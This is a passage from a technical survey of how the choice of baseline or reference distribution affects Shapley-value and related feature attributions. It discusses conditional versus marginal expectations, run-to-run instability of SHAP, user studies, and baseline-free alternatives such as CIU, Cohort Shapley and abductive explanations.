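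They object that marginal values require evaluating the model on off-distribution inputs. Analysts often add computed features, such as x3 = x1x2. For a coalition of x1 and x2, the marginal expectation takes x3 from another record, so it almost never equals x1x2 for the record being explained. As with partial dependence, the model's output at such an input has no clear bearing on a real prediction. Someone can also manipulate explanations by changing the model's outputs at these inputs without changing any real prediction.

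Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional expectations a catch-22. Chen and colleagues reply that the problem isn't unique to Shapley values, since linear regression can also divide credit between correlated features in several ways that predict equally well. The comparison is fair, but a user still has to say which question they are using the attribution to answer.

### Estimating conditional expectations

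The obvious way to estimate E[f(X) | XS = xS] is to average f over the records that match the explained input on S. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when data are so sparse that none of the explained input's values occurs in any other record, every nonempty coalition matches only that input. In each ordering, the first feature added gets the whole difference between the model's output for that input and the average output, and the others get nothing. Averaging over all orderings therefore gives every feature an equal share, regardless of the model.

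They demonstrate this on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features. Their linear model uses only three features, yet the other seven get nonzero conditional attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data makes all ten attributions identical, because exact matches disappear. Accepting records within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as matches reduces sensitivity to noise, but the two widths give different attributions and neither is clearly correct.

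Both objections appear in the diabetes example, but they are separate. Equal shares result from poor estimation, so more data or a better estimate can remove them. Credit for unused features would remain even if the analyst knew the conditional distributions exactly.

The table summarizes the alternatives that Chen and colleagues discuss.

| Approach | How it obtains v(S) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
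| Near matches | Averages f over similar records | Depends on the definition of similarity and fails for many features |
| Parametric distribution | Assumes, for example, normally distributed features | Biased if the assumed form is wrong |
| Generative model | Trains a network to produce plausible absent values | Hard to check for every coalition and needs many evaluations of f |
| Surrogate model | Trains a network to predict f's output from any subset of features | Needs new training for every f |
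| Training with missing features | Trains the original model to accept incomplete inputs | Can't be used on a finished model |
| Separate models | Trains a new model for each coalition | Costly, and describes models other than f |

To train the surrogate, the analyst hides random subsets of the features and trains the network to predict f's output from the rest. This works because the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the conditional expectation of f's output given the visible features. Chen and colleagues consider generative and surrogate models the most promising approaches, and cite evidence that surrogates are more accurate. Outside synthetic data, the true conditional expectations are unknown, so the error of any of these estimates is hard to measure.

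The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP needs no additional model, but it doesn't fully reproduce conditional attributions. Kumar and colleagues note that a tree stores no information about features it never splits on. The algorithm therefore gives these features zero attribution, even if they are informative about the features in the tree.

### Confidence intervals

Estimated attributions usually come without a measure of uncertainty. In September 2026, Gnasso proposed confidence intervals for a global version of the conditional Shapley value. This version is the Shapley effect from the section on variance, before division by the total variance. It equals the average reduction in the mean squared difference between f(x) and the conditional expectation when a feature joins a coalition.

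Gnasso's estimator has three main steps.

1. The analyst divides the records into groups, three in the experiments. For each group, they estimate how the features depend on one another from the remaining records.
2. For each record, they draw random orders of the features and random values for the absent ones, and compute the reduction in squared difference when each feature joins.
3. They average these reductions over all records and use their spread to calculate the interval.

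A noisy estimate of the conditional expectation makes the squared difference too large on average. The estimator corrects this by splitting the random draws in half, computing the difference from each half, and multiplying the two differences.

With five independent features and 500 records, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of the simulations. They were least reliable when features were strongly correlated, which is also when the choice between marginal and conditional values matters most. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for those two contained the true value in 73% and 68% of the simulations, and Gnasso reports that more data don't solve the problem. With a form of dependence that the fitted distribution couldn't represent, the percentages for the affected pair were 80% and 88%. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting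 one importance for the whole group of correlated features, or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

Another simulation compares conditional and marginal importance for f = 2x1 + x3, where the unused x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The true conditional importance of x2 is 1.28, and the method found it significant in all 60 repetitions. Its marginal importance is 0, and the marginal test found it significant in 5% of repetitions. Gnasso concludes that the two measures suit different questions. But the paper also describes the conditional result as a valid statement of the model's use of features, which this simulation contradicts because the model doesn't use x2.

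### Known relations between features

Sometimes the analyst knows which combinations of feature values are impossible and doesn't need to estimate them. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses relations recorded in a database or found in its data. In the paper's example, a loan model uses age and life stage, and age determines life stage. KernelSHAP combines an age of 35 with the life stage "older", taken from another applicant. RelShap fills absent features from the data as the marginal expectation does, but accepts only combinations that satisfy the relations. For one applicant, this changed the attribution of life stage from 0.23, the highest of all features, to 0.

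Lee and colleagues also tested a synthetic model whose predictions for possible inputs depend only on whether age exceeds 50. For impossible inputs, they added an arbitrary amount to the prediction that depends on life stage. The table shows how often each method evaluated coalitions with impossible combinations.

| Method | Coalitions with an impossible combination |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
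| ManifoldShap, which restricts inputs to an estimate of where the data lie | 5.1% |
| Estimated conditional expectation | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

As the arbitrary amount grew, KernelSHAP increasingly ranked life stage above age. RelShap always ranked age first. The other two methods were less sensitive but still ranked life stage first in a substantial fraction of cases. This is good evidence that even a few impossible inputs can distort an explanation, but weaker evidence for RelShap in general, because the test penalizes methods for using exactly the inputs that RelShap excludes by design.

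RelShap's results also depend on the relations being correct. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small dataset can suggest a relation that doesn't hold in general. They also haven't tested whether people find the explanations better. By default, the method allows very unlikely combinations, since these don't violate any rule.

Excluding impossible inputs doesn't determine which features should get credit. If x1 and x2 always record the same measurement, the only permitted inputs are those with x1 = x2. RelShap's value function is then the conditional expectation, so for f = x2 the unused x1 again gets half the credit.

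## How much the choice of reference changes explanations in practice

Small constructed examples show that a different reference can change an attribution completely. How much it changes explanations of ordinary models on ordinary data has to be measured. Some of the variation arises by chance, because SHAP software often draws its reference records at random. Two runs with identical settings can therefore give different attributions.

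### Running the same explanation twice

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same trained model and input, each time with a new draw of 100 reference records. They did this for five types of model on four datasets and compared every pair of runs. The table shows KernelSHAP's results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, which had the highest rates of disagreement about the top three features.

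| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three features | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit applicants | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes patients | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Income survey, Virginia | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Not given |
| Borrowers (Give Me Some Credit) | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

For about two thirds of the borrowers, the most important feature wasn't the same in all five runs, which a lender who ran the software only once would not have known.

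In the product model, small errors can change the ranking of the features. Let x1 and x2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At (1, 1), the exact marginal attributions are 0.375 each. With 100 random records, each estimate has a standard error of only about 0.023. But because the exact values are tied, chance decides which feature ranks first, and two runs disagree half the time.

Hwang and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between attributions, and almost no pair of runs exceeded their threshold. They conclude that distance gives an illusion of stability. But the contrast with the top-three results is partly due to the thresholds. Their formula puts the distance threshold for the borrower data at about 0.125, while random draws moved the attributions an average of only 0.006 to 0.010 from those computed with all the training records. Their threshold for the top three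 is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. The frequencies in the table are better evidence because they don't depend on either threshold.

More reference records reduce the noise. For the borrowers, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 records to 19% with 1,600. For the diabetes patients, it fell to about zero once the reference contained all 313 training records. For the two types of neural network on the German credit data, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed with all 790 training records. Those runs all used the same reference, so the remaining variation must come from KernelSHAP's other random step, the sampling of coalitions. KernelSHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions of 16 features, a limit that covers every coalition only when there are ten features or fewer.

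The extra computation is expensive. One run over 9,000 borrowers with 100 reference records took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

Explanations were generally steadier for confident predictions (probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1) than for uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6), but the borrower data showed the reverse for several types of model. Retraining the model with a new random seed also changed the explanations. On the two small datasets, retraining usually changed them more than redrawing the reference records did, but on the two large ones it changed them less.

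### Stable attributions for a different reference

A larger sample reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove the effect of choosing a different reference distribution. If x2 ranges from 0.5 to 1 in the product model's reference and x1 still ranges from 0 to 1, the exact attributions at (1, 1) are about 0.44 for x1 and 0.19 for x2. Drawing more records from this reference brings the estimates closer to these values, not to the earlier 0.375 each.

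Hwang and colleagues found this difference in a common shortcut, which uses K-Means to summarize the training data as 100 representative points. KernelSHAP weights each point by the number of records it represents. The points vary little between runs, so the attributions are very stable. But a representative point may not be a real record, and the summary has a different distribution from the training data.

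For the borrower data, using K-Means instead of random draws put the attributions roughly three to eight times as far from those computed with all the training records. With K-Means, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of the neural-network comparisons are unreliable because the model outputs in the two sets of runs didn't match. For the decision tree, which doesn't have this problem, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons with K-Means but only 6% with random draws. An analyst who judged the methods by repeatability alone would have picked K-Means, even though its attributions were further from the full-data result.

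In a repeatability test on the diabetes data, two runs of a conditional estimator agreed on the top three features in 83.9% of cases, compared with 77.0% for the marginal version. The conditional estimator used all 313 training records and the marginal one only 100, so the gap may have little to do with conditioning. The test also doesn't measure how much conditional attributions differ from marginal ones.

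Comparisons between whole methods are harder still to interpret. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna and colleagues, compared different explanation methods on the same model and input and drew attention to conflicts between them. Covert and colleagues describe a method by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it analyses and how it summarizes each feature's influence. Two methods can disagree because of any of the three, so a test of the reference, which is part of how features are removed, has to hold the other two fixed.

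### Equal scores, unrelated attributions

Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *OperatorSHAP* and got an apparently contrary result. They explain the predictions of neural operators, networks that take a whole field, such as a temperature map, and predict another. Their explainer, also called OperatorSHAP, is a second network trained to estimate how much each region of the input contributes to the prediction at one point.

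The experiments compared a baseline of zeros with a baseline equal to the average of the field being explained. They used two problems, one-dimensional diffusion–sorption and Darcy flow, in which fluid moves through a porous material and the input is a map of the material's permeability. The score is a weighted R², which measures how well the sum of the attributions in a coalition predicts that coalition's value, and equals 1 if the predictions are perfect. The table gives OperatorSHAP's median scores.

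| Problem | Number of regions | Zero baseline | Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 64 | 0.904 | 0.963 |
| Darcy flow | 1,024 | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Diffusion–sorption | 64 | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion–sorption | 1,024 | 0.994 | 0.915 |

Stiller and colleagues conclude that the baseline doesn't meaningfully affect the score, but their two baselines gave unrelated attributions. They estimated reference attributions separately for each baseline, using a large sampling budget. With 1,024 regions, the median correlation between the two sets was −0.24 for Darcy flow and −0.02 for diffusion–sorption.

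These results are consistent because each baseline defines its own value function, and the score measures the attributions only against that function. One example is f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 at (1, 2, 3), where the three input values average 2.

| Baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Mean, (2, 2, 2) | −3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Both rows predict the value of every coalition exactly, so both score a perfect 1, even though x2 is the most important feature in the first row and has no importance in the second. The score measures how close the value function is to additive and how accurately the software has estimated the attributions, not whether the baseline suits the user's question.

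In Darcy flow, a baseline of zero permeability blocks the fluid, so in the example Stiller and colleagues show, the credit concentrates in the cells around the explained point that control the flow into it. With a baseline of average permeability, fluid can pass everywhere and the whole field contributes. Stiller and colleagues advise against a zero baseline where zero isn't a valid value, as with permeability or density.

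### Deletion tests also need a replacement value

Deletion tests are a common way to judge attributions. They remove features in order of attributed importance, and if the attribution is right, the prediction should change after only a few removals. But the tester has to choose values to replace the removed features, just as the analyst did when computing the attribution.

In the linear example, suppose the tester replaces removed features with 0. Removing x2 then changes the output by 4, and removing x1 or x3 changes it by 3, so the attribution with the zero baseline correctly ranks x2 first. If the replacement is 2, removing x2 changes nothing and removing x1 changes the output by 3, so the attribution with the mean baseline does better. Each attribution scores better on the test that uses its own baseline, which is a simple case of the result from *Back to the Baseline* that the replacement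 can decide which method scores best.

The replacement can also produce an off-distribution input. If the model's confidence then drops sharply, the cause may be the loss of important information or only the unusual input.

A deletion test is still useful when the replacement has a practical meaning. For example, if a broken sensor reports zero, replacing its reading with zero shows how the model's output would change if the sensor failed. The test can't determine which reference to use, but once that choice is made, it can compare two estimates of the same attribution.

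### A test with people

Since these scores can't identify the right reference, another option is to test which explanations help people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews using five datasets on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. The predictions came from logistic regression and from LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees.

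For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. All eight versions used the same display and appeared in random order, and participants didn't know which version they were seeing.

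In the table, a lower deletion score is better. The clarity column compares the odds that participants called an explanation clear with the average over all explanations. The confidence column compares the odds of higher confidence with the odds when participants saw no explanation. In both columns, 1 means no difference. The last column shows how often the displayed attribution had the same leading feature as a more careful calculation.

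| Source of values for absent features | Deletion score | Clarity | Confidence | Same leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 90% |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 83% |
| Uniform draws | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 86% |
| Marginal expectation | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Product of marginals | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 82% |
| Conditional expectation | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 63% |
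| Altered inputs with a different outcome | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 53% |
| Records whose output lies in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 90% |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the worst clarity rating. The deletion score's definition doesn't specify the value that replaces a removed feature. If that value was zero, the test favoured the zero baseline. The last version in the table did best on three other benchmarks, including one that adds features back instead of deleting them, but participants also tended to find it confusing. The product of marginals got the highest clarity rating.

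Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then tested whether benchmark scores for individual explanations predicted the ratings, after accounting for case difficulty and participant experience. No benchmark was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume such explanations are easier to use.

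None of the eight versions reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, but this does not show that they had no effect. For the product of marginals, the estimated odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those without an explanation, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The study also did not test whether benchmark scores predict accuracy, because it related the scores only to clarity and confidence.

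Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the attributions quickly. They consider the estimates accurate and attribute the differences between versions to the definitions. But the last column of the table shows that the displayed leading feature was wrong in more than a third of cases for the conditional expectation and in almost half for altered inputs. These two versions also raised confidence the most, and this effect may come from the definitions, the estimation errors or both.

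They warn that explanations could promote automation bias, or overreliance on a model, because confidence rose and accuracy didn't. The concern is reasonable, but the study didn't report whether participants followed wrong scores more often when they saw an explanation. Five professionals are also too few for firm conclusions about professional analysts, and short experiments can't show how people adapt to explanations over months of use.

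### What to report with an attribution

Stiller and colleagues make the simplest proposal, which is to always report the baseline with the attribution. Hwang and colleagues propose reporting several runs instead of one. Their example is a German credit applicant whom the model rated 94% likely to be a bad risk.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
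|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

This applicant had no feature that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. That is an extreme case, since the median applicant in the dataset had three. The report would keep a lender from naming existing credits as a main reason for the refusal based on a single run. It wouldn't reveal the problem with K-Means, because the K-Means runs agree with one another, so the reader also needs to know where the reference records came from.

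In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) want providers to supply cards that state in plain language what a user may conclude from an explanation. Their main example is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would reverse a decision. A refused applicant learns that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would be enough. On the card, the provider adds that larger savings would also be enough, that the advice holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that changing jobs could alter the decision. The provider has to verify these statements for the model in question. A second card, for SHAP in medical diagnosis, includes several attributions so that the user can see how stable they are, and information on whether they relate to the prediction at all.

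There is little evidence yet that such cards help. Günther and colleagues list the proposal, the mathematical guarantees behind the two cards and an analysis of the EU's AI Act as their contributions, but no test on users. They cite earlier work in which people found counterfactual explanations easier to understand when these gave a region of acceptable values instead of a single point. A test of the cards would have to record people's decisions as well as their ratings, because explanations in the fraud and credit reviews changed how confident people felt without reliably making them more accurate.

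## Methods that avoid a baseline or a training distribution

Many measures of feature influence require the user to choose a baseline or supply a reference distribution, and the distribution can also produce impossible inputs. Derivatives need neither but describe only the effect of very small changes. Several other methods are meant to avoid one or both requirements, but each needs something else instead.

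| Method | What it does without | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual importance | Baseline and distribution | A range for each feature |
| Cohort Shapley | Baseline, invented inputs and access to f | Records with predictions, and a rule for which records are similar |
| Neutral baseline | A baseline picked by hand | A decision threshold and each feature's distribution |
| Abductive explanation | Baseline and distribution | A domain, and a definition of "the same output" |
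| Verified perturbation analysis | Baseline and distribution | A region around the explained input |

### Contextual importance and utility

Kary Främling introduced contextual importance and utility (CIU) in the 1990s. He took the idea from decision theory, where the importance of a criterion is its weight in the decision. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) illustrates importance and utility with a student's average grade. The importance of a course is its number of credits, and its utility is the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 1. These values don't show whether a course had a positive or negative influence on the average, which would require a comparison, for example with the grades of other students.

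For a model f, CIU varies feature j over its range and keeps the other features at their values in the explained input. Let ymin_j(x) and ymax_j(x) be the lowest and highest outputs this produces, and let ymin and ymax be the lowest and highest outputs when all features vary. If a higher output is better, the two measures are

CI_j(x) = [ymax_j(x) − ymin_j(x)] / [ymax − ymin]

CU_j(x) = [f(x) − ymin_j(x)] / [ymax_j(x) − ymin_j(x)].

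Contextual importance (CI) is the difference between the highest and lowest points of the record's individual conditional expectation curve, as a share of the whole output range. Contextual utility (CU) is the position of the current output between those two points. To estimate them, the software evaluates f at the explained input, at both ends of the feature's range and at random values in between. This gives exact results if f only rises or only falls with the feature, but it can miss a narrow peak.

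The table applies the formulas to the product model.

| Input | Range of both features | Importance of x1, x2 | Utility of x1, x2 | Joint importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 to 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 to 1 | 0, 0 | Undefined | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 to 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

At (1, 1), changing either feature alone can move the output over its whole range, so the importances add up to 2. At (0, 0), each feature's importance is 0 although their joint importance is 1. CIU changes one feature by the longest possible step, but like other single-feature changes, it misses an effect that requires both features to change.

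Varying features in groups can avoid this. In *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, Patil and Främling (2023) do so for predictions of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, with groups they call "family" and "wealth". They define the joint importance of all features as 1. Someone has to choose which groups to examine, because d features form 2^d − 1 of them.

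The last row of the table uses the same function and input as the first but assumes a different range. An analyst who knows the permitted values can supply the ranges without any data. Otherwise the ranges come from the training set, which the Python package for CIU uses for nothing else. For classifiers, the package assumes that the overall output range is 0 to 1. If a fraud model never returns a probability above 0.2, every importance will therefore be at most 0.2, even for all the features together.

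Varying one feature over its full range can easily produce off-distribution inputs. Främling accepts this but considers it harmless if the outputs stay within their permitted range, as he says those of ensemble models typically do. That seems too lenient, given the random forests in Hooker and Mentch's simulations. Their predictions could not leave the range of the training outcomes, but in corners of the feature space without training data they still changed with a feature that had no real effect.

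### How the reference comes back

Users often want to know whether a feature raised or lowered the output. For this Främling defines contextual influence as

CI_j(x) · (CU_j(x) − u0),

where u0 is a utility that counts as neutral. His default is 0.5. At (1, 1) in the product model, with ranges from 0 to 1, each feature's influence is then 0.5. With u0 = 0 it is 1, and with u0 = 1 it is 0. Patil and Främling suggest 0 for detecting intrusions into a computer system, where each warning sign can only add to the suspicion. Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, explains a predicted survival probability of 61% for an eight-year-old Titanic passenger and sets u0 to the average survival probability of 40.4%, to match the reference that SHAP uses.

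The neutral value of 0.5 is independent of the data and the model, as Främling says, but its meaning depends on both. Multiplying out the formula shows that contextual influence compares f(x) with the midpoint between ymin_j(x) and ymax_j(x). In a linear model, the output reaches that midpoint when the feature is in the middle of its range. The influence is then βj times the feature's distance from that middle, divided by the overall output range. Apart from the division, a baseline method gives the same result when its baseline is the middle of every feature's range.

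Contextual importance itself uses no baseline, which can be useful. If an applicant's values all equal the baseline, methods that use one give every feature an attribution of zero, which Främling calls a null explanation. CIU would still show which features could change that applicant's score.

### Cohort Shapley

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, require explanations to use only inputs that have occurred. Their method, Cohort Shapley, selects records and never changes a feature value.

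1. For each feature, the analyst decides which records count as similar to the explained one. They might require the same category, or a value within some distance δ.
2. For each coalition S, they collect the records that are similar on every feature in S. These records form the cohort.
3. They set v(S) to the average prediction in the cohort.
4. They compute the Shapley value of this game.

The cohort for the empty coalition is the whole dataset. A feature gets credit if restricting the cohort to records that resemble the explained record on that feature changes the average prediction. An auditor who has the predictions can do the calculation without access to the model f.

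If the analyst sorts all features into bins, v(S) is the conditional expectation in the binned data. Cohort Shapley is therefore close to the near-match estimate of conditional attributions described earlier, but its similarity rule is part of the definition, so there is no true value that a better rule would approach. The table shows how the rule affects the results for the product model at (1, 1), given a very large dataset in which x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

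| Largest distance δ that counts as similar | Average output in the final cohort | Attribution of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The attributions add up to the final cohort's average minus the overall average of 0.25, so with a wide rule they don't fully account for the record's own prediction.

In a small dataset, a very narrow rule can give all features equal credit, as exact matching did in the diabetes example. In the later paper *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) cite research on similar problems in which a few bins, perhaps ten at most, captured most of the benefit. They admit that binning can seem arbitrary but consider it more transparent than training a second black-box model to estimate the conditional distributions.

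### Credit for a feature the model never used

The 2023 paper gives an example with three yes/no features and f = x1 − 2x2. If all eight combinations are equally common, the attributions at (0, 0, 0) are −0.5, 1 and 0. If (1, 1, 0) is impossible and the other seven are equally common, the attribution to x3 at the same point is 2/63, or about 0.03, even though f doesn't use x3. The average output is −3/7 over all seven records and −1/3 over the three with x3 = 0, so knowing that x3 = 0 slightly raises the expected output.

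With the same seven records, every feature of the function x1x2(1 − x3) gets zero, because the function differs from 0 only at the impossible combination. This is reasonable for someone who cares about real cases, but an auditor can't use it to learn what the program would do with a faulty record.

Mase and colleagues think it is an advantage in fairness audits to credit features that a model does not use. They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary commercial tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend, using published data on 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida. Race is not an input to COMPAS, but it had a positive attribution in the prediction for every Black defendant and a negative one for every White defendant.

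They also explained the residuals (actual outcomes minus predictions), which a method that only queries f can't do. The average attribution of race was −0.036 for Black defendants and 0.054 for White defendants. On average, Black defendants were rearrested less often than predicted and White defendants more often.

These figures are evidence of a racial pattern in the errors, but they don't show how the pattern arises. Mase and colleagues cite other work that found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. They also say the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits.

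### Solving for a neutral baseline

If a lender refuses applicants above a certain predicted risk, that threshold is a natural reference output. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, look for a baseline input at which the model's output equals this threshold, α. Many inputs usually satisfy that condition, so they choose one where every feature is at the same quantile of its own distribution.

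1. The analyst finds out which features raise the output and which lower it.
2. For a fraction p, they build an input from quantiles. Each feature that raises the output takes the value that a fraction p of the data fall below. Each feature that lowers it takes the corresponding value for 1 − p.
3. They start at p = 0, which gives the lowest output, and increase p in small steps until the output is within a set tolerance of α.

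For example, with a model that predicts default, the procedure would raise debt from its minimum and lower income from its maximum. Step 2 makes sense only if the model is monotonic, meaning that each feature always pushes the output in the same direction. The existence proof also assumes continuity, so that the output can't jump over α. Izzo and colleagues prove that the search works for a single-layer perceptron, which applies an increasing function to a weighted sum.

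For networks with hidden layers, which are generally not monotonic in their inputs, Izzo and colleagues treat each unit as a small perceptron and work backwards from the output to find the values each unit needs from the layer before. This produces many baselines, which they use together in an expanded copy of the network. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

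The product model is monotonic from 0 to 1, so the simple search works. With a threshold of 0.5, all three baselines in the table are neutral.

| Baseline | Where it comes from | Attribution of x1 at (1, 1) | Attribution of x2 at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | Equal quantiles, both features uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.62, 0.81) | Equal quantiles, x2 uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
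| (0.5, 1) | Another input with output 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The threshold sets the total to be divided, which is 0.5 in each row. The equal-quantile rule and the features' distributions determine how that total is divided, so the method still needs data, though only on one feature at a time.

Tests by Izzo and colleagues on synthetic data and credit-card defaults give modest support for the neutral baseline. They replaced features with their baseline values and measured how far the predicted log-odds were from zero. This distance fell steadily to zero on both kinds of data only with the neutral baseline. But it had to end at zero, because they had chosen that baseline to give a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to log-odds of zero. In a test with retrained models, the neutral baseline did best on the credit data, while baselines drawn from the data did best on the synthetic data.

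*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) also places the baseline on the decision boundary. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues argue that a black image that looks neutral to a person may not be neutral for the network. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and uses a fixed criterion to select one for each explained input. This avoids the monotonicity assumption, but the choice between points such as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.5, 1) now depends on the criterion. Different inputs can also get different baselines, which makes their attributions harder to compare. So far the experiments use only synthetic data.

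### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation identifies a set of features that is enough to settle a prediction, such as the facts that were enough for an applicant to be refused, instead of giving each feature a number. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define it as a set of features that, when fixed at their values in x, guarantees the model's prediction whatever values the other features take. No feature can be removed from the set without losing the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values, if free to vary while the others stay fixed, can change the prediction. Again, no feature can be removed without losing this property. Neither definition requires the fewest possible features, so explanations of the same prediction can differ in size.

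The product model with features that are 0 or 1 is logical AND.

| Input | Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |
| (0, 0) | 0 | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} |

At (1, 1), both features are needed to guarantee the output, because if only one is fixed at 1, the other could be 0. At (0, 0), either feature suffices, because a 0 in either one guarantees an output of 0. This describes the (0, 0) case better than the derivative, the single-feature change or contextual importance, which all gave zero. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, since otherwise one could change the prediction without changing the features that guarantee it.

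Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if at least one abductive explanation contains it. Their example function returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. At (1, 1, 1), the explanations are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so all three features are relevant. At (1, 0, 1), the only explanation is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant to this prediction even though the function uses it when x1 = 0. They use such cases to argue against Shapley values.

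The definition uses no baseline or distribution, but it does depend on the domain. Suppose a classifier approves an applicant if x1x2 is at least 0.5, and an applicant has x1 = x2 = 1. If both features can range from 0 to 1, both values are needed to guarantee approval. If they can range only from 0.5 to 1, x1 = 1 alone guarantees approval, and so does x2 = 1. The domain also includes combinations that never occur. If two binary features x1 and x2 always record the same measurement, either one determines the output of x1 AND x2 for every real record, but the explanation at (1, 1) still lists both because the domain includes (0, 1) and (1, 0).

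For a numerical output, the analyst must also choose how large a change counts as a different output. If the output had to match exactly, the explanation would have to include nearly every feature that has any effect.

### The cost of a guarantee

Finding one explanation takes d checks, one for each feature. The procedure starts with all d features fixed and releases them one at a time. If releasing a feature allows the output to change, the procedure fixes that feature again. Otherwise, it leaves the feature free. The explanation can depend on the order in which features are released. For AND at (0, 0), releasing x1 first leaves {x2} as the explanation, and releasing x2 first leaves {x1}.

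The checks take most of the computation, because each one has to cover every combination of values of the released features. Huang and Marques-Silva's algorithms take time polynomial in the size of the function's truth table. For d yes/no features, the table has 2^d rows, as many as there are coalitions in an exact Shapley calculation. Listing every explanation can take even longer. If a majority of 21 yes/no features decides the output and all of them are 1, any 11 of them guarantee the output, and there are 352,716 sets of 11.

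For some types of model, software can analyse the model's structure instead of using the table. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) reports that early work of this kind on neural networks was limited to small inputs and shallow networks. Later researchers grouped pixels or analysed a local substitute for the network. With a substitute, the guarantee applies to the substitute rather than to the original network.

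### Bounding the output over a region

Verified perturbation analysis covers only the part of the domain near x, such as all inputs in which no feature differs from its value in x by more than ε. It passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer to compute lower and upper bounds on every class score. No input in the region can produce a score outside these bounds.

The bounds can be much too wide. If x1 lies between 0 and 1 and the network computes x1 − x1 in two separate steps, simple range arithmetic gives −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

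Fel and colleagues turned the bounds into an importance score called EVA.

1. They compute the overlap, which is the highest upper bound among the other classes minus the lower bound of the predicted class. If it is zero or less, no input in the region can change the prediction.
2. They hold a feature, or a group of features, at its value in x and compute the overlap again.
3. The importance of the feature or group is the decrease in overlap.

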